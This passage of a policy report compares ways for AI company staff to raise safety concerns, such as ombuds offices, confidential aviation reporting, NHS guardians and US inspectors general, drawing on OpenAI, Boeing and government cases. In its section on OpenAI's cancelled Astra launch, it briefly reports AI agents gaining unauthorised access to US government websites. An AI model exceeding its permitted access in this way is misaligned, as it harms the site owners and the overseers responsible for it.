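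OpenAI has not disclosed which information the three mishandled, which policies they broke or what harm it feared, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) found no outside review that had tested either account. Both accounts could be partly true. If many employees talk too freely to outside researchers and a company punishes only its critics for it, the critics broke a rule and the company retaliated. Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI. To find out, an independent reviewer would need to read the policy and the messages and check how the company treated other staff who had done the same thing.

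In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, also over an alleged leak. He later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had sent outside researchers a safety document with the sensitive parts removed, and that the company had told him he was fired partly because of a memo he wrote to the board about weak security. OpenAI disputed his account. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in both, safety staff needed to consult outsiders, the rules on doing so were apparently unclear, and only the company could decide afterwards whether staff had broken them.

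Other employees become less willing to speak regardless of who is right. Wang complained that staff who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". If the three did something plainly wrong, OpenAI could reassure everyone else by explaining which rule they broke, without revealing the information itself. Until it does, a cautious employee will avoid everything the three are known to have done, including talking to METR.

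### Did objections change what leaders did?

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said Astra did not meet the high safety standards required.

News coverage tied these decisions to the agents' misbehaviour, which by then included unauthorised access to US government websites, and did not credit staff objections. The timing doesn't rule out those objections as a cause, because in the same few weeks Coxon resigned, chief executives called for a slowdown, and the Times published the story about the ignored emails, which appeared the week OpenAI dropped Astra.

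Still, the emails allow a rough comparison. Before the breach, two employees asked for more careful testing and didn't get it. After the breach, the same company stopped training its best models. The breach seems to have led to a change that the emails had not, although safety staff may well have used it to win arguments they had been losing. Perhaps nobody had to push back over Astra. If Jain's team tested the model, found that it fell short and told the executives, who agreed, then the company's ordinary process worked. That would be good evidence for deferring, at least at a company that has just been alarmed by a breach.

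The other reversals also came under outside pressure. OpenAI changed its exit agreements after Vox exposed them. In May 2025 it abandoned a plan to end its nonprofit's control over the business. Former employees had opposed the plan in an open letter and a court filing, but OpenAI attributed the change to discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge it. Nearly the whole staff revolted in November 2023 and got the chief executive reinstated, but Microsoft and other investors were pushing for that too.

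So employees appear to have the most influence when leaders also face another threat, such as a newspaper, a prosecutor or their own software getting out of control. Employees who object may still matter in such cases because they can tell outsiders what to look for. Vox was able to write about the exit agreements only because someone had refused to keep quiet about them.

### Concerns that never become news

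All of this evidence comes from disputes that went badly enough to become public. If an evaluator asks for another 200 attempts and her manager agrees, the press won't report it.

Suppose staff at each of two companies raise 100 serious concerns. Leaders deal with 70 of them at the first company and 20 at the second. At both companies, 1% of the concerns that leaders deal with and 20% of those they ignore become news.

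- The first company produces about 0.7 stories about leaders who listened (70 × 0.01) and 6 about leaders who didn't (30 × 0.2). About 90% of its coverage is bad.
- The second produces 0.2 good stories and 16 bad ones. About 99% of its coverage is bad.

A reader who saw ten stories about each company could barely tell them apart, although one listens more than three times as often as the other. The company that listens less would produce more than twice as many stories, but readers can't interpret that difference without knowing how many concerns staff raised at each, and no AI company's total is public.

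The bias can also run the other way, because the exit agreements were designed to keep criticism out of the news, and an employee who gives up after the first cold reply leaves no public record either. Google DeepMind rarely appears in these episodes, which could mean that its leaders listen better or that its staff keep quieter. There are a few examples of quiet influence, such as Amanda Askell's account of her part in launch discussions at Anthropic. Anthropic's delay to pre-training may be another. Someone on its security team may have pushed for it for weeks, or the executives may have planned it from the start.

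## Ombuds offices and confidential reporting services

An employer sets up an ombuds office so that staff can discuss a problem in confidence with someone outside their chain of command, who may help them settle it quietly. Most of the disputes these offices handle never become news. Confidential reporting services collect written reports from a whole industry and pass on warnings without naming anyone. Staff are more willing to talk to both because neither can order a company to do anything, but this also makes it easier for leaders to ignore them.

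### A visit to the ombuds

If the evaluator's company had an ombuds office, her visit might go like this:

1. The ombuds explains the rules. What she says stays in the room unless she agrees otherwise, the office can't investigate or decide anything, and talking to it doesn't count as a formal complaint.
2. She describes the shortened test. The ombuds helps her separate what she knows from what she suspects about the manager's motives.
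3. They go through her options, such as asking the manager for an explanation, writing to an executive, filing a formal complaint or letting the matter drop. The ombuds may help her plan a difficult conversation.
4. If she agrees, the ombuds approaches someone on her behalf, perhaps asking the head of testing how often teams stop tests early, without revealing who wants to know.
5. She decides what to do. The ombuds keeps no file on her, but can later tell senior leaders that several people have complained about shortened tests and recommend a fix.

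Ombuds follow four professional standards: independence, neutrality, confidentiality and informality. To be independent, an ombuds must hold no other job that could compromise the role. In January 2026, the International Ombuds Association proposed clarifying that the office should also report to whatever level of senior leadership its independence requires. In many companies that would be the chief executive, but an office that hears complaints about the chief executive's launch decisions would need to report to the board.

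Neutrality means that the ombuds doesn't take sides, even with the person who asked for help. The association now calls this impartiality. *IOA Standards of Practice Ethical Principles FAQs* (2020) explains that many ombuds thought "neutrality" sounded too passive for people who are supposed to promote a fair process. The evaluator can expect the ombuds to take her seriously, but not to be her ally or assume that the manager is guilty.

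UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice* commit its ombuds to keeping no permanent records and sharing nothing outside the office without permission, unless the ombuds decides there is an imminent threat of serious harm. This exception is easy to apply to an employee who threatens to hurt a colleague, but it is much less clear whether it covers a launch next week that might help someone attack a hospital. An AI company should settle how broadly the exception applies before anyone uses the office, because a broad interpretation will frighten people away and a narrow one may lead the ombuds to keep quiet about a disaster.

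Courts may not honor an ombuds office's promise of confidentiality. In 1997 a US federal appeals court refused to let the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas keep its ombudsman's conversations with staff out of a lawsuit. In February 2026 the American Bar Association urged states to pass a model law on ombuds practice. The International Ombuds Association welcomed the move as recognition that confidentiality is important.

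Informality means that an ombuds office stays out of formal procedures. The University of California's declaration of best practices limits its ombuds offices' role in investigating, keeping records and judging disputes. An office that could punish the manager would have to hear the manager's side, keep evidence and probably identify the accuser. Because an ombuds office can't punish the manager, both the evaluator and the manager can speak freely. But if the manager refuses to run the other 200 attempts, the ombuds can only try to persuade somebody else.

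### When telling the ombuds doesn't count

An employee can also leave the ombuds office believing she has told the company about a danger when, officially, she hasn't. The International Ombudsman Association's *Standards of Practice*, an older version of the profession's rules, stated that communications to an ombuds "are not notice to the organization". The ombuds could only tell people where they could give formal notice.

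This protects confidentiality, because a company that officially knows about a problem may have to investigate it. But it can hurt an employee who later suffers retaliation, because her legal case may depend on showing that her employer knew she had reported something. A confidential conversation that left no record won't show that. If the evaluator wants proof that she reported the problem, she also needs to send a dated memo.

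The rules also make it awkward to pool concerns. If four of her colleagues visited separately, the ombuds would know that five people were worried about the same test but couldn't tell any of them about the others. The ombuds could ask each for permission to put them in touch, or to take the combined story to leadership without names. A good ombuds would probably do this, but it depends on one person remembering conversations that the office doesn't record.

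There is little good evidence that ombuds offices work. In 2016 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the rest of the federal government on procedure, published a study of federal ombuds offices. The study credited them with spotting problems that agencies had missed or ignored and with settling disputes before they became lawsuits, and the Conference recommended that other agencies consider creating such offices. But the study relied heavily on what ombuds reported about their own work, and outsiders can check little of that work when an office destroys its notes.

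### Guardians in England's health service

England's health service has tried something similar on a much larger scale. After a scandal over patients' deaths and neglect at Stafford Hospital, a 2015 review led by the lawyer Robert Francis recommended that every hospital trust appoint someone staff could approach with concerns. These Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who are appointed by their own employers, listen in confidence, as an ombuds does, but also press the organisation for an answer.

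There were about 200 guardians in 2017. By March 2026 there were 1,519, serving 820 organisations, according to the National Guardian's Office's final *Annual Report* (2026). Staff brought them 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25. This increase may not reflect growing trust, because the number of guardians grew even faster and the average caseload fell from about 35 a year to 25.

In the first half of 2025/26, 17% of cases involved patient safety or quality, while 42% involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour and 39% involved the safety and wellbeing of workers. An AI company's ombuds should likewise expect many more complaints about managers than about models. Some of the complaints about managers may be the first sign of a problem with a model, as the evaluator's could be.

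People who use guardians seem fairly satisfied. Of those who gave feedback, 74% said they would speak up again, though there were only 5,304 responses for 18,113 cases. Guardians recorded signs of retaliation in 2.6% of cases, far below the 44–46% found in surveys of people who reported misconduct. Retaliation often comes months later, when the guardian may no longer be in touch with the person, so 2.6% is best read as a minimum.

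The health service's 2025 staff survey is less encouraging. It found that 71% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 61% and 48%. All four fell from the year before, and the overall score for speaking up was the lowest in five years. The declines don't show that guardians failed, since nobody knows what the figures would have been without them. But the gaps show that even with guardians in place, some staff feel safe speaking up without being confident that it will change anything.

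Some guardians lack the resources to do the job. In a 2022 evaluation, Aled Jones and colleagues found that trusts differed widely in how they set up and resourced the role. The national office took 184 support calls from April 2025 to March 2026, and 37% came from guardians who needed help in their role, often because leaders gave them too little support or protected time.

The National Guardian's Office, which those guardians were calling, has since closed. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review of patient safety by Penny Dash recommended abolishing it, and the government agreed to close it at the end of June 2026, according to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026). The guardians remain because the standard contract for health service providers still requires them. NHS England, which oversees the service, took over their training and support in July 2026, and trusts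 and other providers became more responsible for making the arrangements work.

Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that this would have a "chilling effect" on staff. It is too early to know whether they were right. But a guardian whose hospital ignores a concern must now ask for help from the body that runs the system, rather than from a separate office that could speak for itself. The episode also shows that a government can remove such an office even when demand for its service is at a record high.

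### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots reported it to their own company, but the company had no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

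The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to run the programme. Since 1976, the FAA has paid for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System and offered protection from penalties, while NASA, which has no power over pilots, has received the reports.

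The protection is limited. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the FAA can still find that someone broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unfit for the job.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
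- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA requires them to have at least 10 years' experience in a field such as flying, air traffic control or aircraft maintenance (NASA, 2021). They combine reports about the same event and sometimes phone a sender to ask for details. They then remove anything that could identify the sender, send back the slip with the sender's name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original report.

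If a report describes a hazard, the analysts can alert whoever is able to fix it. One alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather. Another led the FAA to correct charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern. These are small repairs. An airline's own safety department might never have learned that other companies' pilots were having the same trouble.

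According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023 and issued 243 alerts, or about one for every 437 reports. By April 2026 it was receiving more than 10,000 reports a month, NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter announced. The volume of reports shows that people in aviation trust the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented, which is very hard to measure.

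NASA doesn't verify the reports and can't make anyone act on an alert. The January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people, shows what can happen when the authority in charge doesn't act. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes there, but neither analysed it properly nor acted on recommendations from local controllers.

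### Boeing's engineers

The closest parallel to the evaluator's position may be at Boeing. The FAA authorises about 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, to inspect planes and approve designs on its behalf. But Boeing pays them, and its managers have schedules to meet. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that companies with this kind of authority routinely do more than 90% of the certification work on large airliners.

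After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that some unit members had felt pressure to approve work or overlook problems. In a 2019 Boeing survey, 40.1% of respondents reported interference and 37.1% feared retaliation for reporting it. In 2022 Boeing set up an ombuds programme to give unit members a neutral third party who could advise them on any work-related concern.

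A survey that year by an outside firm, Integrity Lab, found much lower figures, with 13.9% reporting interference and 24.1% fearing retaliation. The ombuds programme can explain little of the improvement, because the survey took place in May, when Boeing was still establishing the programme or had only just done so. Boeing had also reorganised the unit members' management and improved training, and the FAA had given each member a named contact at the agency. The two surveys also differed in who ran them and in their questions. Still, reported interference fell by about two-thirds and fear by only about a third, which may be because people stay afraid for some time after their managers start behaving better.

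In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress published its findings on Boeing, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. After more than 250 interviews, the panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them, because managers could still affect unit members' pay and the order in which they would be laid off. Managers might also investigate complaints from their own reporting chain. Employees doubted that Boeing's online reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their own managers. When the panel asked for evidence that Boeing's measures to protect unit members' work were effective, Boeing supplied no figures.

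A disputed case at Boeing shows why pay matters. According to SPEEA (2024), the engineers' union, two engineers it represented insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo some engineering work on its 777 and 787 planes. Their manager later admitted giving them poor ratings at the request of the managers who had to resubmit the work. One engineer left and the other filed a Speak Up complaint. Boeing said its investigators found no evidence of retaliation. An ombuds could have advised the engineers but not changed their ratings.

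The FAA was slow to resolve formal complaints. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed to the FAA. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. Meanwhile, FAA managers who didn't know these investigations were under way proposed letting Boeing issue final certificates for its 737 and 787 planes again.

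Boeing reports that a 2025 survey of more than 900 employees found a statistically significant improvement in perceptions of interference since 2022, but it gives no percentages. It also says the number of Speak Up reports nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which it attributes to growing trust. That may well be true, but more problems would also lead to more reports.

### How the three compare

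The five tests of an overseer show what these arrangements have in common.

| Test | Health service guardians | Aviation reporting system | Boeing's ombuds programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The guardian's employer | NASA | Boeing |
| Who pays? | The employer | The FAA | Boeing |
| What can it see? | What staff bring, plus the employer's replies | What people report, plus follow-up calls | What unit members bring |
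| Does it understand the work? | Varies by guardian | Yes, through experienced analysts | Unclear from Boeing's public account |
| What can it do? | Press for an answer | Issue alerts and publish reports without names | Advise and assist |

The aviation system does best on independence and expertise. All three are weak on the last test, and none can delay a decision. The guardians and Boeing's ombuds are closer to the people who could fix a problem, but more dependent on them.

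### An ombuds for AI companies

An ombuds for an AI company would first need permission to hear confidential information. The evaluator can't explain her worry about the test without revealing something about the model's abilities, so her contract would have to allow her to discuss confidential work with the ombuds. If the work involved classified information, the ombuds would also need a government security clearance and a secure place to talk. Secrecy needn't rule out an ombuds, since even the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos has had one.

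The service would also need technical advisers. Third Opinion's experts answer general questions without seeing confidential material, but an adviser with clearance could read the logs and judge whether the later attempts were getting further. The service couldn't match NASA's requirement of 10 years' experience, because nobody has been testing models like these for that long. Most of the advisers would have to be people who had recently left AI companies, so the service should at least require them to disclose any shares they still own and bar them from cases about their former employers.

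The third requirement is reports from several companies. Two developers may use similar tests, and staff at one may find a flaw that staff at the other missed, much as United's pilots learned about the mountain before TWA's did. An office inside one company can't link that flaw to the other company's tests, but an industry-wide hotline like Kevin Frazier's could.

But a service for AI companies couldn't simply copy NASA's methods. At NASA's rate of one alert for every 437 reports, a service as busy as Psst, which gets about 100 requests a year, would issue one alert roughly every four years. Analysts would have to investigate each serious report instead of waiting for a pattern across thousands. Removing names would also protect employees less, because so few people know about any one test. The service could partly solve this as routine inquiries do, by sending every frontier company the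 same alert and asking each to check whether its recent tests had run to completion.

The protection would have to be different too. Pilots who report to NASA are usually admitting their own mistakes and fear a penalty from the regulator, which can promise not to impose one. The evaluator is reporting someone else's decision and fears retaliation from her employer. NASA can't stop an airline from firing a pilot, and an AI reporting service couldn't stop her employer from firing her unless it was backed by a law or an enforceable contract.

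Even if analysts read the evaluator's report within NASA's five working days, a report sent a week before launch would leave them only a day or two to reach somebody who could postpone it. An ombuds inside the company could call the head of testing the same afternoon. So the company would do well to have both. The internal office could handle urgent questions and, if the evaluator agrees, send the outside service an account that other companies can learn from.

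If the chief executive sees the full numbers and decides to launch anyway, an ombuds can do little more than tell the evaluator where to file a formal complaint.

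## Inspectors general

An ombuds can read the evaluator's logs only if the company agrees, whereas a US federal inspector general could demand them. Inspectors general investigate the government agencies they work in and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can find out far more than an ombuds, but they can't order changes either. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, which tested how well a law can protect them.

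### How the office works

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, partly because agencies' own auditors worked for the people whose programmes they audited. The number of offices has grown from the original 12 to 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president appoints half the inspectors, including those at the big departments, and the Senate confirms them. Agency heads appoint the rest.

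An agency head can't stop an inspector general from opening an investigation, except in some national security cases. Inspectors can read the agency's records, subpoena documents, question people under oath and hire their own staff. Employees can complain to them in confidence, and an inspector may reveal a complainant's name without consent only if doing so is unavoidable during an investigation.

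Every six months the inspector sends a report to the agency head, who must pass it to Congress within 30 days. The head can add comments but can't alter the text. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the deadline is seven days. Most inspectors must also publish their audits and recommendations online within three days of giving the agency the final version. After that, they depend on embarrassment, on prosecutors if they find a crime, and on Congress, which controls the agency's budget.

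Under such a system, the evaluator's manager could no longer decide what leadership hears about the 200 missing attempts, and the chief executive couldn't keep the matter from everyone outside the company.

### A complaint from Phoenix

In October 2013, Sam Foote, a doctor at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs. He alleged that managers were hiding long waits by keeping patients off the official waiting list, and that some patients had died waiting. Investigators visited in December. Foote thought they were moving too slowly, so he also went to a congressional committee and a newspaper. In April 2014, the committee's chairman raised the allegations at a hearing.

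In an interim report on 28 May, the inspector's office said it had found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for a doctor but weren't on the official list. In a sample of 226 patients, the average wait was 115 days, while the hospital had reported 24. The secretary of veterans affairs resigned two days later. The office published its final report in August with 24 recommendations, and the department accepted all of them.

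The process took ten months, and much of the visible progress came after Congress and the press got involved. The office also wrote in its final report that it couldn't "conclusively assert" that delays had caused deaths. That sentence wasn't in the first draft the department saw, and some members of Congress suspected the department had asked for it. The acting inspector denied this. Agencies see drafts so they can correct mistakes, but this also lets them argue for softer findings.

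A ten-month wait would be useless to an evaluator with a week until launch. She would need something like the interim report, covering only how many attempts the team planned and how many it ran.

### Urgent concerns

Staff at intelligence agencies have an extra problem, because most of what they might complain about is secret. A 1998 law gave them a way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress. The employee first reports it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still contact the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions for keeping the information secure.

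The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The evaluator could therefore use a similar route to report a misleading test summary, but probably not to argue that a 3% chance of a successful attack is too high.

In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to complain about a phone call in which Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire consulted the Justice Department, which advised that the complaint fell outside the law because it didn't concern an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so he didn't forward it.

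Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after its date. The process set out in the law takes at most 21 days. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

The complaint reached Congress without the officer having to leak it, but it nearly got no further than Maguire, who worked for the man it was about. An AI company that copied this route should let the inspector send a complaint directly to its intended recipient, with a copy to the chief executive.

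### Savings, recommendations and retaliation

Inspectors general often defend their budgets by citing the money they save. For 2023, their council reported $93.1 billion in potential savings on combined budgets of about $3.5 billion, or roughly $26 for every dollar spent. *Weakening the watchdogs*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, credits inspectors general with saving taxpayers tens of billions of dollars a year.

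The $26 figure is not a measured return because it includes potential savings. If an inspector recommends recovering $100 million from a contractor and the agency agrees, the council can count $100 million, even if the agency eventually collects only $30 million. Lawfare describes a Senate report on the dismissed inspectors that also adds potential savings to actual ones. Agencies might have recovered some of the money without an inspector, and answering inquiries costs them money. Even so, inspectors may well pay for themselves many times over.

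An AI company should be especially wary of copying this measure, because an inspector who got the company to run the missing 200 attempts would save no money and might cost it a week of sales.

The share of recommendations that agencies carry out would be a better guide, but there's no good figure for all inspectors general combined. A public database lists open recommendations but doesn't show what share agencies have completed. The nearest comparison is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which can't order changes either. Agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. This suggests that advice without enforcement can have a lot of influence, although an auditor can raise its rate by recommending things agencies were already willing to do.

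The record on retaliation is worse. In 2018 The Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 retaliation complaints at six intelligence agencies. Employees had won one of them, after 742 days. They would have won about 30 at the 16% rate found in companies' own investigations. The comparison is rough, since many of the 190 complaints may never have been fully investigated. Still, the review gives an employee little reason to expect an inspector general to protect her career.

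Inquiries at the Pentagon have also been slow. GAO found that the defence department's inspector general took an average of 526 days to close military retaliation cases in 2013 and 2014, against a requirement of 180. The War Horse describes Shannon Bencs, a Navy officer who received poor performance reviews after blowing the whistle. The inspector general's office found no link between the two in its preliminary findings. She had expected the office to protect the Navy, though her disappointment doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

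### How independent are they?

The political scientist Paul Light argued in *Monitoring Government* (1993) that inspectors had come to focus on small rule violations, which are easy to count, rather than on whether programmes worked. In the same way, an inspector at an AI company could check that every test form had a signature without asking whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

In *The Accountability State* (2017), Nadia Hilliard compared the inspector general offices at the departments of Justice, State and Homeland Security and found that they had developed very differently under much the same law. Much depended on who ran them and on their relationship with Congress.

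Acting inspectors general may want the permanent job, which could make them easier to pressure. However, in a GAO survey described by the Congressional Research Service, some inspectors and staff said acting inspectors were no less independent, because they have the same powers and are usually career officials. People judge their own independence poorly, so the survey alone would be weak evidence, but events in 2025 and 2026 gave it some unexpected support.

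### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025 the White House personnel office dismissed 17 inspectors general by CBS News's count, or 18 by the Congressional Research Service's, in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the substantive reason for each removal that the law required. Congress had tightened that rule two years earlier. PBS reported that Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, complained about the missing notice but said there might have been good reasons for the dismissals.

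Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* says she reasoned that the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice requirement therefore protected about a month's work. It evidently didn't deter Trump, but it can still deter a president who fears an argument with Congress.

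In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Although the case was about a trade commissioner, the ruling makes it harder to see how Congress could let presidents remove inspectors only for misconduct, as some reformers had wanted. The inspectors' lawsuit resumed in July, when Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

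A less famous rule, in force since 2022, held up better. When an inspector general's post falls vacant, the deputy takes over unless the president picks another experienced official from an inspector general's office and explains the choice to Congress. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a 2026 analysis from Executive Functions, found that the administration had mostly complied, so career officials were running most of the offices. Trump needed Senate confirmation to install an ally permanently, and the Senate had confirmed eight new inspectors general, most of them with ties to the administration.

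The same analysis compares two inspectors general at the defence department. Steven Stebbins, a career official serving temporarily, published a very critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, from both parties, had asked for the report. His successor, Platte Moring, froze a staff proposal to review military strikes on suspected drug boats because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first. Moring had the stronger formal position because the Senate had confirmed him, but Stebbins had senators waiting for his report.

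### Where things stood in late 2026

Cheryl Mason, the inspector general who now heads the office that investigated Phoenix, was previously a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she oversees. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reported in August that she had stopped issuing early public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Mason confirmed the change, called the alerts burdensome and said her office remained independent. Someone in the evaluator's position would need early alerts most of all.

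Other cases are less clear. Executive Functions credits the Labor Department's new inspector general, a former Republican congressman, with aggressively investigating the labour secretary, and several people around her left their jobs. NOTUS reported that he had fired the official leading that inquiry and that its findings were still unpublished after the secretary left. Both accounts may be accurate. At Homeland Security, an inspector general whom Trump appointed in his first term told Congress that the secretary's team had "systematically obstructed" his office.

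In the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, inspectors' offices at Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and about 25% fewer investigative reports than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to Partnership for Public Service figures that NOTUS cites. Newhouse (2026) noted in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* that the average office had also lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024. Audits fell slightly less than staffing did, so the drop in output may mostly reflect having fewer people. Fear would affect which subjects inspectors avoid more than how many reports they issue, and it is hard to measure because nobody can count the reports they decided not to write.

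Funding was another weak point. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the inspectors' council for more than a month, which took several inspectors' websites and some pages for reporting wrongdoing offline. A House bill would abolish the council and give some of its work to the same office. In November 2026 Jay Lerner, a former inspector general, described inspectors as caught between the administration's priorities and their legal independence, and thought the debate over reform was nearing a decisive point (Lerner (2026), *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*).

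### Two ways to copy the model

An AI company could appoint its own inspector, who would report to the board. Or the government could place its own evaluators inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, proposes. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Here is how the two compare with a federal inspector on the five tests of an overseer:

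| Test | Federal inspector general | Company inspector | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes it? | The president or the agency head | The board | A regulator under the president |
| Who pays? | Congress | The company | Congress |
| What can it see? | The agency's records, by law | Whatever the company allows | Whatever the law allows |
| Does it understand the work? | Varies; the law asks for skills such as auditing, law or investigation | Yes, if it hires people who have run such tests | Only if the government can recruit them |
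| What can it do? | Publish, and report to Congress | Report to the board | Report to a regulator that could block a model |

The company inspector could act fastest. If the evaluator complained in the morning, the inspector could have the test plan and the logs by the afternoon. But a federal inspector whom the agency head ignores can go to Congress, whose members have their own powers and their own voters, while a company inspector would have no similar body to turn to if the board ignored the complaint. The directors may also have a reason to ignore it if they own shares or have already approved the launch.

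A company could copy some of the better federal rules. At agencies run by a board or commission, removing the inspector takes a two-thirds vote. The Postal Service's inspector can be removed only for a cause such as neglect of duty, and only if seven of the nine governors agree. The Supreme Court's ruling about presidents doesn't stop a private company from promising its inspector the same protections. The company could also name a deputy who takes over automatically and send the inspector's reports, unaltered, to a regulator. But it could later rewrite these rules, just as Anthropic rewrote its training pledge.

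A company would find it much harder to get rid of government evaluators. If they worked at several companies, they could notice that two companies had cut the same kind of test short. They would also have a better claim to settle disputes about acceptable risk, because Congress could authorize the regulator they worked for to decide how much danger the public should bear.

Their weaknesses would be different. The government would struggle to match the pay of companies whose staff own shares worth millions, and evaluators who hope to work at those companies later may go easy on them. People who share an office with a company's staff for years can also start to see things the company's way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits this by moving them to another site after at most seven years. Inspectors independent of the company would still answer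 to the government. The commission rejected Michael Peck's objection to running Diablo Canyon, although he had been its senior inspector there. A president who wanted American companies to release models faster could put pressure on the regulator, and after the Supreme Court's ruling, a law protecting the regulator's head from dismissal might not survive.

Evaluators also differ from inspectors general in that their main job would be to test models. An evaluator who sees only the manager's summary could be misled just as leadership was. To learn about the missing attempts, evaluators would need the right to demand the original test plan, and staff would need to be able to talk to them in confidence. Even then, Congress would have to require evaluators to follow up on what they heard, or they could listen to a complaint and do nothing about it.

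## Ethics boards, safety committees and trustees

An ethics board, a standing group usually made up of outsiders, can review a product before its launch, whereas an inspector general mostly reports on things that have already happened. The hypothetical evaluator would want to know whether she can reach such a board and whether it can stop anything, and few boards do well on both.

### Google's council and Axon's board

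On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council was due to meet four times that year and had no power over Google's products. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

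The petition got results quickly, but giving up an advisory council did Google little harm beyond embarrassment. The petitioners had also asked for a different council, but they got no council at all.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting facial recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Board members had pleaded with the company not to, and nine of them resigned within days.

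Axon paused the project as news of the resignations broke. The resignations probably contributed, though the plan had also drawn a lot of public criticism. Resigning worked better than staying quiet would have, but the nine could not resign again over a later decision. Their departure did not give the board a veto, and Axon lost the advisers most willing to oppose it. Axon later set up a new advisory council, and in 2023 it bought a company that makes drones for police and soldiers.

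Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, treat such failures as problems of design. They identify five choices a company has to make:

1. What is the board responsible for?
2. What is its legal structure?
3. Who sits on it?
4. How does it make decisions, and do they bind the company?
5. What resources does it have?

Google gave its council a vague task and no binding powers, and chose a member whom thousands of its staff rejected. Axon's board members knew their subject and had a clear process for reviewing products, but the company could ignore the results. None of the five questions is directly about whether employees can reach the board, and at both companies the board dealt mainly with management.

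### Meta's Oversight Board

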